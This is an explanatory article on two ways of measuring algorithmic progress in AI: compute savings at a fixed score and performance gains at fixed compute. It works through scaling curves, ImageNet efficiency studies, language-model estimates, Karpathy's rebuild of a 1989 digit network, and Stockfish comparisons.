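# Two Measures of Algorithmic Progress: Compute Savings at a Fixed Score and Performance Gains at Fixed Compute

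## Scaling curves and the two ways to compare methods

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in the methods for training AI systems, as distinct from growth in the computation used for training. Researchers measure it in two ways. Compute savings are the factor by which a new method reduces the computation needed to reach a fixed score. Performance gain is the improvement in score when the old and new methods use the same amount of computation. For the same pair of methods, one measure can look large while the other looks small.

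### What counts as an algorithmic improvement

A modern AI system is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training runs the network on examples and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines a training algorithm as everything in this process except the compute, a broad definition that suits the subject well.

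A method includes the architecture, which is how the parts of the network connect. The best-known architectural change in language modelling replaced the LSTM, which reads text in order and carries a memory forward, with the Transformer, which relates all the words in a passage to one another directly. A method also includes the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the parameters, and the rest of the training recipe, such as how large the adjustments are at each stage of a run. It also includes how a developer divides a fixed amount of compute between network size and training data. The same compute can train a large network on little text or a smaller network on more, and a better split gives a better system.

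Data handling is a borderline case of algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, treat algorithmic innovation, data and compute as three separate drivers of AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, groups algorithms and data together as "software". Its article *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer, because better data may account for most of the improvement. The wider grouping is more practical for comparing two methods, because well-filtered training text raises the score at a given amount of compute just as a better optimizer does, and a comparison of finished systems can rarely separate the two effects.

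Algorithmic progress excludes cheaper computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes hardware progress, which raises the number of operations per dollar, from algorithmic progress, which raises performance per operation. If the price of chips halves, a training run costs less even though the method hasn't changed. For this reason, Hernandez and Brown count operations. They point out that a cost in dollars combines the effect of better algorithms with those of faster chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware.

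### Training compute and scores

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a machine's speed.) For an image classifier, Hernandez and Brown multiply the operations per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through it. For language models, a common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or fragments of words). *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses it. Training a network with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

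The compute count usually covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it. This matters most in distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The small model's own training compute can be tiny, so a count that ignores the larger model shows a big gain in efficiency, as Epoch AI notes.

Scores include accuracy, the share of test items that a system gets right, and loss, a measure of error for which lower is better. For language models, loss is the average prediction error on held-out text, which the model did not see in training. The usual version is cross-entropy. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one in ten, and 4.61 for one in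 a hundred. A model with an average loss of 2.30 therefore typically gives the right token a probability of about one in ten.

These units are hard to convert into one another, and equal steps in the same unit can represent different amounts of improvement. Hernandez and Brown compare a rise in accuracy from 89% to 94% with a rise from 94.99% to 99.99%. Each is five percentage points, but the first removes a little under half of the errors and the second removes all but about one in 500. Loss depends on the text and on how the system splits it into tokens, so two loss figures are comparable only when both of these are the same.

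### Two curves on one chart

A scaling curve plots the score one method reaches against the logarithm of training compute. As compute increases, the network and its training data both grow, in whatever proportion the method prescribes. Because a careless run is poor evidence of what a method can achieve, researchers commonly train many networks of different sizes and keep only the runs that no run with less compute has beaten.

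The logarithmic axis gives equal lengths to equal multiples, so that the step from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP is as wide as the step from 10^21 to 10^22. Part of the reason is sheer range. Gundlach and colleagues work with small experiments at around 10^16 FLOP and put the budgets of 2023 at about 10^22. On an ordinary axis one metre long, with the 2023 budget at the far end, the small experiment would sit a thousandth of a millimetre from zero. The other reason is that the returns to compute look simplest this way. Many scores improve by roughly the same amount each time the budget is multiplied by the same factor, which makes the curve close to a straight line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write this as

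capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the steepness of the line, or the return on a given multiple of compute, and b is its height. A method with a higher b gets more from every budget.

Suppose we train models with an old method and a new one at five compute budgets and get the following invented test scores.

| Training compute (10^21 FLOP) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
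| Score, old method | 40 | 43 | 46 | 49 | 52 |
| Score, new method | 46 | 49 | 52 | 55 | 58 |

On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, the two methods are straight lines, with the new above the old, and each rises three points for every doubling of compute. The old method is the reference method, which the new one is compared against.

Compute savings are the horizontal distance between two scaling curves at a fixed score, called the threshold. At a threshold of 52, the old method needs 16 × 10^21 FLOP and the new one needs 4 × 10^21, so the new method saves a factor of four. By convention, savings are reported as a ratio rather than a difference. At a threshold of 46, the old method needs 4 × 10^21 FLOP and the new one needs 1 × 10^21. The new method saves far fewer operations here, but the factor is still four, and the distance on the logarithmic axis is the same.

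The performance gain is the vertical distance between the curves at a fixed compute budget. At 4 × 10^21 FLOP, the old method scores 46 and the new one 52, a gain of six points. On a chart of loss, the better method has the lower curve, so the gain is a distance downwards.

Researchers often express an improvement as a multiple of training compute, called a compute-equivalent gain, whether the improvement saves compute or raises performance. Gundlach and colleagues define this gain as a function of the compute budget, so it can vary. If the old method uses a budget C, and the new method reaches equal performance with C divided by f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that budget. In the table, f equals four wherever both lines reach the score in question. Epoch AI defines a related quantity, effective compute, as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, so a developer who uses 4 × 10^21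 FLOP on the new method has the equivalent of 16 × 10^21 on the old one.

The compute savings at the new method's top score are also harder to estimate from real evidence than from the table. To match that score of 58, the old method would need 64 × 10^21 FLOP, four times the compute of the largest run in the table. Estimating the savings requires either training the old method at a scale where nobody has used it or assuming that its line continues to that scale. The performance gain at 16 × 10^21 FLOP, by contrast, needs only the two runs in the last column.

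### The power law for loss

Straight lines describe some scores well over some ranges. Loss behaves differently: its curve flattens as compute grows. The usual description is a power law, which applies after a constant has been subtracted from the loss:

L − E = A × C^(−a)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute.

E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute is expected to remove because text is partly unpredictable. If half of all sentences that begin "She ordered a cup of" continue with "tea" and half with "coffee", the best possible predictor gives each word a probability of one half and still has a loss of 0.69 whichever word follows. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that E depends only on the task, so a larger network or more data does not change it. Researchers cannot observe E directly, so they estimate it by fitting the formula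 to their results. Gundlach and colleagues collect fits for large bodies of web text, which put E between about 1.7 and 2.0.

The left-hand side, L − E, is the reducible loss, the part that better training could remove. It is uncertain because E is uncertain. A model with a loss of 2.5 has a reducible loss of 0.8 if E is 1.7 but only 0.5 if E is 2.0.

A sets the height of the curve. It equals the reducible loss at a budget of one FLOP, which has no practical meaning, but if two methods have the same exponent, the one with the smaller A has a lower reducible loss at every budget.

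The scaling exponent, a, is the power at which reducible loss falls as compute grows, so a larger value means a steeper curve. Exponents for language models are small. Gundlach and colleagues report values between about 0.09 and 0.15 for Transformers. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies reducible loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, a reduction of roughly a fifth.

The compute needed for each further reduction in loss rises steeply. For example, let E be 2, A be 100 and a be 0.1, so that 10^20 FLOP gives a reducible loss of 1 and a total loss of 3. The table lists the compute needed for successive reductions of 0.1.

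| Loss | Reducible loss | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 × 10^20 | – |
| 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 × 10^20 | 2.9 |
| 2.8 | 0.8 | 9.3 × 10^20 | 3.2 |
| 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.5 × 10^21 | 3.8 |
| 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 4.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 6.2 |

Each further reduction of 0.1 in reducible loss multiplies the required compute by a larger factor than the last. The first step multiplies it by less than three, and the fifth by more than six, from a level already 165 times the starting compute. Halving the reducible loss, from 1.0 to 0.5, takes 1,024 times the starting compute.

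The flattening disappears if both axes are logarithmic and the vertical axis shows reducible loss. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log(L − E) = log A − a × log C, a straight line with slope −a. Many published charts use this form, which makes exponents easy to compare but can hide how little the loss changes at high compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns about extending such lines, because different experimental conditions can give different slopes. The law is therefore a local description of data, not a universal theorem.

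In the first invented example, the lines were straight and parallel, so the savings were fourfold at every threshold, the gain was six points at every budget, and either number was enough to work out the other. When the curve flattens, as it does for loss, a constant factor of savings corresponds to a shrinking gain in score. When the new method has a larger exponent than the old, the curves spread apart, and the savings also change with the budget. An improvement is called scale-independent if it saves the same factor at every budget, and scale-dependent if the savings vary. A report that a method is "four times more efficient" is therefore incomplete. When do the savings and the gain support the same conclusion about how much a new method has achieved, and when does a reader need both, together with the threshold or budget at which they were measured?

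## Compute savings at a fixed score

To measure compute savings over several years, a researcher picks a score that an early system reached, finds the least compute each later method needs to reach it, and fits a rate of decline to the results. Computer scientists have long compared ordinary algorithms in much the same way. Two sorting programs both produce a correctly sorted list, so the better program is the one that takes fewer steps. Training a neural network has no such natural endpoint, because the score can always be a little higher or lower, so the researcher has to choose a target score. Much of the difficulty with this measure comes from that choice.

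### The 44-fold saving on ImageNet

Hernandez and Brown applied the procedure to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which a program has to name the object in each picture. They took their threshold from AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. In their tests, AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the pictures, a measure called top-5 accuracy.

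They trained 15 networks from public code, including AlexNet, and recorded how many passes through the training images each one needed to become at least as accurate as AlexNet. For a sixteenth network, EfficientNet, they got the figure from its designers. Only the compute up to that point counts, so any accuracy a network gained afterward doesn't affect its result.

Every network trained on the same set of about 1.28 million images, so comparing their compute requires only the number of passes and the operations per image. The table lists AlexNet and the five later networks that each set a new record for the least compute.

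| Network | Year | Passes needed | Billion operations per image | Savings relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

AlexNet used 69.3 billion operations on each training image over its whole run (90 passes at 0.77 billion each). EfficientNet-b0 used 1.56 billion (4 passes at 0.39 billion each), which is 44 times fewer. GoogLeNet did more than twice AlexNet's work per image on each pass but trained in a tenth of the passes, while the ShuffleNets cut the work per image on each pass by a factor of more than five.

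The other ten networks set no record, though some were very good. VGG-11's final accuracy was nearly eight points higher than AlexNet's, but it used about 1.4 times as much compute to reach AlexNet's level. ResNet-50, a landmark design from 2015, needed almost twice as much compute as the older GoogLeNet, partly because it is larger than the task requires. When Hernandez and Brown shrank it to a more suitable size, its compute fell by a factor of 2.1, to slightly below GoogLeNet's. Finding the least compute a method needs therefore requires testing different network sizes as well as the published version.

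Converting a total saving into a pace takes one formula:

halving time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(savings)

For a 44-fold saving over seven years, the halving time is 84 × 0.693 / 3.78, or a little over 15 months. Hernandez and Brown report a halving every 16 months. They also made rougher calculations of this kind for machine translation, Go and the video game Dota 2.

The figure of 44 is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the early part of each network's training, which designers seldom try to improve. In the first runs, many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly the 31st pass, when the standard recipe cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) by a factor of ten. When Hernandez and Brown changed the recipe so that the learning rate fell smoothly, the measured savings often rose by a factor of two to four, although the final accuracies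 barely changed.

Another weakness of the 44-fold estimate is that it depends on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data and spent the remaining third of its compute on the last 0.3 points. If its designers had stopped at 62 passes, the saving would have been 30-fold. Other biases lower the estimate. The experiment's copy of AlexNet started from better initial parameter values than the original, and nobody had tuned the later networks to reach 2012-level accuracy quickly. Hernandez and Brown think 44 is probably too low.

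### Reading the rate from a fitted curve

Researchers can also estimate the pace of progress without picking a threshold. They collect many published results at various scores and compute budgets, fit one formula that relates the score to compute, data and publication date, and calculate the pace from the coefficients.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did this with more than a hundred ImageNet results. They left out re-implementations of older networks, and also networks that came from an automated search over designs, a rule that on its face excludes EfficientNet. Apart from random error, their formula is

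accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

where C stands for effective compute, D for effective data, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Accuracy here is top-1 accuracy, for which only the program's single best guess counts. Effective compute depends on the date as well as on the operations performed:

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(training compute)

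One more year of research raises C by α_year, and doubling the training compute raises it by α_compute × ln 2. Dividing the second amount by the first gives the number of years of research that raise C as much as doubling compute does. With the fitted values of 0.154 for α_compute and 0.159 for α_year, this is 0.67 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamplings of their data and reported an average of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months.

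Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the same approach to text. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all with results on one of three standard collections of English text. Their formula for loss has one term that shrinks as the number of parameters N grows and another that shrinks as the number of training tokens D grows:

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

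N_eff and D_eff are the actual N and D multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date. The formula leaves out the irreducible loss, which Ho and colleagues could not estimate well from their data. When they included it as a check, it made no practical difference to the pace.

In the fitted model, algorithmic progress adds about 6% a year to the effective number of parameters (N) and about 90% a year to the effective amount of data (D), both as continuous rates. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up to about 96% a year, and effective compute doubles every 8.7 months. The median over resampled data is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Ho and colleagues usually round these figures to eight months and 5 to 14. Neither rate is distinguishable from zero by itself. The data show that newer methods need fewer resources in total, but not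 whether the saving is in the size of the network or the amount of text.

This approach has to assume that progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor every year and at every scale. Under that assumption, the fitted pace implies that methods improved by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000. Nobody trained a 2014 method with enough compute to check the larger figure.

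Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who says he is far from expert on this subject, objects to the assumption itself. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he imagines that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, and that nobody invents anything in between. A model fitted to those years would still show a tenfold algorithmic improvement, because developers were using the same invention at larger scales. The objection applies to the fitted approach in particular, because counting the compute needed to reach one fixed score doesn't credit an old invention again each time someone trains a bigger model with it.

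### How the threshold changes the answer

Erdil and Besiroglu chose a fitted curve partly because they distrusted single thresholds. Early methods can reach an easy threshold with somewhat more compute, so later methods appear to save little, but early methods may need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard threshold, which makes the saving enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate the problem with estimates at five levels of top-1 accuracy.

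| Threshold (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

The fastest pace is more than ten times the slowest, but almost all of the difference comes from the last row. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time shortens by less than a third.

The pattern follows from the fitted formula, in which accuracy is σ(C) × σ(D) and so can't exceed σ(D) however much compute a developer uses. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the published coefficients put that ceiling at about 86% for a method from 2012 and 88% for one from 2021. Solving the formula for the compute needed in each of those years gives halving times within 4% of the first four rows. At a threshold of 84%, the 2012 method is close to its ceiling, where each extra point of accuracy takes many times more compute, so the saving grows sharply. At 88%,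 the 2012 method can't reach the threshold, so the formula gives no halving time. Erdil and Besiroglu don't explain how they obtained 0.67 months, and the number is best read as a sign that the threshold is at the edge of what the fitted curve can reach.

The same table weakens one of their explanations for finding a halving time of nine months where Hernandez and Brown found 16, which is that the earlier study used a low threshold. That threshold was AlexNet's top-1 accuracy, about 63%, and the newer estimates near that accuracy are between seven and eight months, so a low threshold doesn't bring the figure close to 16. Differences in which networks were chosen and how compute was counted seem likelier causes.

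Hernandez and Brown also measured savings at ResNet-50's level, a top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. The compute needed to reach it fell tenfold over about four years, with a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as at AlexNet's level. They had expected a larger difference.

Results for language models are more mixed. Before relying on their fitted curve, Ho and colleagues tried the direct procedure at the levels of three well-known models. They found halving times of 14.9 months at Megatron-LM's level, 5.9 months at GPT-2's and 6.9 months at Gopher's. Difficulty can't explain the gap between the Megatron-LM and GPT-2 results, because the models compared with each had overlapping losses, 2.87 to 3.06 for Megatron-LM and 2.79 to 2.93 for GPT-2. Much of the disagreement must come from having few models with known training compute near each level. At a much easier threshold, a loss of 5.3, Gundlach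 and colleagues found that all the innovations they tested together reduced compute only about 7.9-fold relative to an LSTM.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of the threshold without this kind of noise. Suppose an old method's accuracy is 80 − 40/√C, where C is the training compute in units of 10^18 FLOP, and a new method from four years later has an accuracy of 90 − 40/√C. The new method is ten points better at every level of compute, but the compute savings depend on the score at which we measure them.

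| Threshold (accuracy, %) | Compute, old method (10^18 FLOP) | Compute, new method (10^18 FLOP) | Savings | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 1.8 | 2.25 | 41 |
| 70 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 75 | 64 | 7.1 | 9 | 15 |
| 78 | 400 | 11.1 | 36 | 9 |
| 79 | 1,600 | 13.2 | 121 | 7 |
| 80 | never reaches it | 16 | none | none |

The two methods are the same in every row. The old method's curve flattens as it approaches 80%, and its horizontal distance from the new method's curve grows without limit.

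### Matching the old score or the new one

At a given budget, a researcher can measure the horizontal distance between the two curves at either the old method's score or the new method's score. In the invented example, 4 × 10^18 FLOP gives an accuracy of 60% with the old method and 70% with the new one. The new method can reach 60% with 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, a saving of 2.25 times. The old method needs 16 × 10^18 FLOP to reach 70%, which is four times the budget. Both answers are correct, and they would be equal if the two curves were parallel straight lines.

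Hernandez and Brown match the old score. They use AlexNet's score as the threshold and measure how much less compute later networks take to reach it. Gundlach and colleagues do the same with their function f(C). Ho and colleagues also match the old score to estimate the value of the Chinchilla scaling rule, a 2022 correction to the way developers divide compute between network size and training text. For each budget, they find the best loss under the previous rule and calculate how much compute it takes to reach the same loss under the Chinchilla rule. The saving is 1.75-fold at the scale of GPT-2 and fourfold at the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model from 2022.

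Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compare training compute at the score a model reaches after it has been improved. They study post-training enhancements, which are techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. These techniques raise scores on different tests in different units, so the paper converts the gains into training compute. For a model trained with compute C, they measure its score with the enhancement, then estimate C′, the training compute the same kind of model would need to reach that score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

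They also describe an alternative they call equally valid, which measures how much less compute an enhanced model needs to reach the same score. They warn that the two definitions give different values whenever the gain depends on scale. When the old model's curve flattens, measuring the extra compute it needs to match the new score gives the larger number, so two studies that each report a gain of four may not have found gains of the same size.

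Some researchers mix the two definitions. Ho and colleagues define the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain as the increase in compute that would improve performance as much as the Transformer did, but they calculate it as a reduction in compute at equal loss. The difference matters little in their case, because the gain in their fitted formula changes only from 6.6-fold at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2-fold at 10^25. Epoch AI's summary of the study describes the pace of progress both as a fall in the compute needed for a given performance and as the increase in scale that developers would have needed without innovation.

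To find how much compute the old method needs to match the new score, researchers need results for that method at a larger scale. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and usually gave only a lower bound. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute and still scored lower, so the gain from the tools is equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Such a comparison sets a minimum for both definitions, provided that the two models differ only in scale and in the enhancement. Davidson and colleagues list Toolformer as one of two cases in which the models came from different families, which makes the estimate less reliable.

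### When the old method never reaches the score

If the old method can't reach the threshold with any amount of compute, the compute multiplier is undefined. The last row of the invented table shows a simple case. In real research, the problem appears whenever a system does something for the first time.

No earlier system had matched AlexNet's accuracy, so the 44-fold saving counts only progress made after that breakthrough. Hernandez and Brown suggest that AlexNet also greatly reduced the compute needed to reach its level of accuracy, but they don't estimate by how much. As a comparison, they say that scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, until it matched the Go program AlphaGo might have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, or more. For a method such as brute-force search, the multiplier would be astronomical and would mean very little. In such cases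 they recommend looking at the whole scaling curve instead of a single multiplier.

Davidson and colleagues face the same difficulty with agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run code, store notes or browse the web. A model without this software can't browse the web, however much compute its developers use to train it. A multiplier comparing an agent with a larger model that lacks the software is therefore meaningless for tasks that need browsing, and they propose comparing one agent design with another.

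A nearly flat curve is more misleading than a completely flat one because it still produces an estimate. Minerva is a version of Google's PaLM trained further on scientific papers with their mathematical notation intact. With 8 billion parameters, it beats the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on MATH, a test of hard competition problems, which supports a gain of more than 67-fold. To get an exact figure, Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the score against the logarithm of compute and extended it, which gave a gain of 1,700-fold. When Minerva also generated many answers to each question and submitted the most common one, the estimate rose to 1,200,000-fold. On GSM8k, a test of easier word problems, the estimate for the same combination was 6-fold. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the straight-line fit is the cause.

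The same method can produce a large number from two data points. LATS, an agent program that searches through possible sequences of actions, scored 71 on a question-answering test on which an earlier agent program scored 32. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which used roughly ten times as much training compute, raised the score by 15 points. At that rate, the 39-point improvement is equivalent to 39/15, or 2.6, tenfold increases in training compute, a factor of about 400. Davidson and colleagues describe that estimate as very uncertain. In such cases, it is safer to report the compute used by the largest model without the enhancement and state that it still fell short, which gives a minimum for the compute needed to match the score without extrapolation.

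Published results are also biased toward large multipliers, because researchers are more likely to compare a new technique with a bigger model when the comparison makes the technique look good. Techniques look best in this comparison on tests where extra compute helps least.

### Advances that save no operations

Some improvements make training cheaper without changing the number of operations. Byrnes includes hardware-specific optimisations here, such as better ways to spread work across chips and FlashAttention, a faster way to run the Transformer's central calculation. FlashAttention cut the time for some training runs by a factor of three. He argues that a FLOP metric wouldn't capture such work, although it matters just as much for cost. The gains from this work are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.

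Byrnes gives the example of nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small language model, which matches the score of GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge questions. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a nearly 600-fold saving. Byrnes guesses that this might break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisation and 8 from better training data. On that guess, the saving in operations would be only 40-fold. He adds that better data probably matters more for reasoning and knowledge questions than for average prediction error, so a threshold based on loss would give a different figure.

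Long context is a harder case. A model's context is the amount of preceding text it can use at once. In the original Transformer, the memory needed for a long context left the chips idle most of the time, and later designs reduced that memory. Byrnes considers these advances very important but doesn't know how to quantify them. His remark about FLOP metrics concerns hardware optimisation, though longer context does show up partly as compute savings, because a model that can use more of the preceding text predicts the next word better. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate, from published relations between context length and loss, that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress.

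That estimate covers only the effect on average prediction error. A model with a long context can also answer questions about a whole book, and no amount of extra training compute would let a model limited to a few pages match its score. Byrnes doesn't count several other advances as efficiency gains, including training on human preferences, long reasoning before an answer, and handling images as well as text.

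## Performance gains at a fixed compute budget

A researcher can choose an amount of compute and find the best score a method reaches with it, rather than choosing a score and finding the least compute that reaches it. To measure the gain, the researcher trains the old and new methods with the same compute, tests both on the same material, and subtracts one score from the other. Each method needs tuning at that budget, because a badly sized network makes a good method look poor. The researcher also has to decide what the budget covers.

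### What to hold fixed

Training FLOP is a natural budget for comparing methods because the count doesn't depend on the machine, but it leaves out the compute needed to run the finished system. For example, having Minerva answer each question many times multiplied the compute per question without adding to its training compute. Under a limit on compute per question, this technique would have to be compared with other uses of the same compute, such as a larger network that answers once.

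A compute budget set as time on a particular machine is easier to check than one set in FLOPs. It also captures speedups from hardware-specific work such as FlashAttention, which a FLOP count misses. But the result then depends on that machine, and a method that suits one chip may run badly on another.

Researchers can also fix the training data. One method may then pass over the same examples many more times than another, so the comparison may hide a large difference in compute. This happened in one of the best-known comparisons of old and new methods.

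### Rebuilding a 1989 digit reader

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images, each 16 by 16 pixels. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it in modern software and added newer techniques one at a time.

The original data had probably disappeared, so Karpathy made a substitute by shrinking images from MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits. His copy of the old network misclassified 4.09% of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 5.00% in the 1989 paper. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

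| Change | Passes through the training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 4.09% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW optimizer | 23 | 3.59% |
| Randomly shifted images | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and ReLU | 80 | 1.59% |

The 1989 network was trained to output numbers close to +1 for the right digit and −1 for the others. Karpathy replaced this with the cross-entropy loss, now the standard for classification. The network then learned its training images perfectly but did slightly worse on new ones than before, a problem called overfitting. Switching to AdamW, a newer optimizer that also pulls the parameters toward zero, raised accuracy on new images above its original level.

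Karpathy got the largest improvement by randomly shifting the training images by up to one pixel, which reduces overfitting because the network keeps seeing slightly different versions of them. He then added dropout, which also reduces overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training, and replaced the old activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output) with a simpler one called ReLU. Changing the activation function alone had made little difference.

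In total, the number of mistakes fell from 82 to 32, a reduction of about 60%. Erdil and Besiroglu say this took no additional compute or data, but Karpathy's own account supports only the claim about data. The training set and the time the finished network takes to classify a digit stayed the same, but the final version made 80 passes through the images instead of 23. Karpathy estimates that training took almost four times as long, which in 1989 would have meant nearly 12 days instead of three.

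At the original 23 passes, the only improvement he reports comes from the new loss and optimizer together, which cut mistakes by 12%, from 82 to 72. A different set of 2,007 test digits could easily shrink or widen that gap. He doesn't report what image shifting and dropout achieve in 23 passes.

The 60% figure can still count as a performance gain at fixed compute if the budget is the larger one, 80 passes. Karpathy found that training the original setup for longer didn't improve it substantially, so at 80 passes the old network would make roughly 80 mistakes and the new one 32. Extra passes alone would never bring the old network down to 32 mistakes, so the compute savings at that score are undefined, even though the performance gain can be calculated.

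Karpathy also tried a miniature Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them with a Transformer. He gave it roughly as many parameters and operations as the 1989 network, which slides small filters across the image. It did not perform as well as the older network, although much larger Vision Transformers are among the strongest image classifiers in Erdil and Besiroglu's data.

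The rebuild also shows that, under a strict time limit, the choice of chip would influence which method came out ahead. LeCun's training run took three days on a 1989 workstation, and Karpathy's copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop processor. The same training was slower on an A100, a graphics chip designed for this kind of work. Such chips are fast only when they process many numbers at once, and the network was tiny and learned from one image at a time. Karpathy expected a further speed-up of about 100-fold from training on all the images together, but that would be a different training method.

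### Chess engines on equal hardware

Chess programs, usually called engines, are convenient for this kind of comparison because old versions still run and two engines can play each other. The budget is the compute an engine uses to choose its moves, not the compute used to train it. Testers fix this budget by giving both engines the same processor and the same amount of time.

The score is an Elo rating. Arpad Elo devised the system for human players, and *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) explains its central assumption, which is that a player's performance varies from game to game around an average, following a normal distribution. An average club player has a rating of about 1500, and players of national standard are above 2000. Only differences between ratings matter. The usual modern formula predicts the share of points the stronger player will win, counting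 a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in rating. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 to 76%, and a lead of 400 to 91%.

In 2022, Tom Adamczewski studied how chess engines had improved at a fixed processor clock speed. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he found that hardware had been roughly twice as important as software in the history of computer chess. Bob Hyatt, the programmer of the engine Crafty, found a similar split in an older experiment, described in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014). On the same hardware, Crafty 23.4 rated 360 Elo points above a version 15 years older, and in his comparison, hardware accounted for about two thirds of the total improvement.

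*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish is a free engine that has long been among the strongest. On the CCRL list, which rates engines against one another, the newer version is 379 points stronger. The list's testers adjust thinking time to each machine's speed, so this is a performance gain at roughly equal compute. By the formula above, Stockfish 13 should take about 90% of the points in a match against Stockfish 3 on equal terms.

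The post also measures how much better hardware helped the old engine. A good desktop processor costing less than $1,000 let Stockfish examine about 10 million positions a second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, almost eight times as many. Running Stockfish 3 with eight times the compute closed 189 Elo points of the gap with Stockfish 13. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13 completely. The performance gain between the two versions is therefore 379 Elo points, and the compute savings are about 32-fold.

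The post concludes from these figures that compute explains 30% to 50% of the progress and algorithms the rest. The lower figure comes from dividing 189 by 631, a larger estimate of the gap that I treat below as a matter of units. The calculation is flawed, though, because if the 379 points were measured at equal compute, they all came from software, and the 189 points from faster processors should be added to them. That gives a total of 568, of which software supplied about two thirds. This assumes that Stockfish 13 would gain as much as Stockfish 3 from the faster processor. It would probably gain less, which would make the software share larger.

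Software therefore accounts for about a third of the progress in Hyatt's comparison and about two thirds in this one, although the performance gains on equal hardware were almost the same, 360 and 379 points. Much of the difference in shares comes from how fast hardware improved in each period, which does not affect a performance gain measured at a fixed compute budget.

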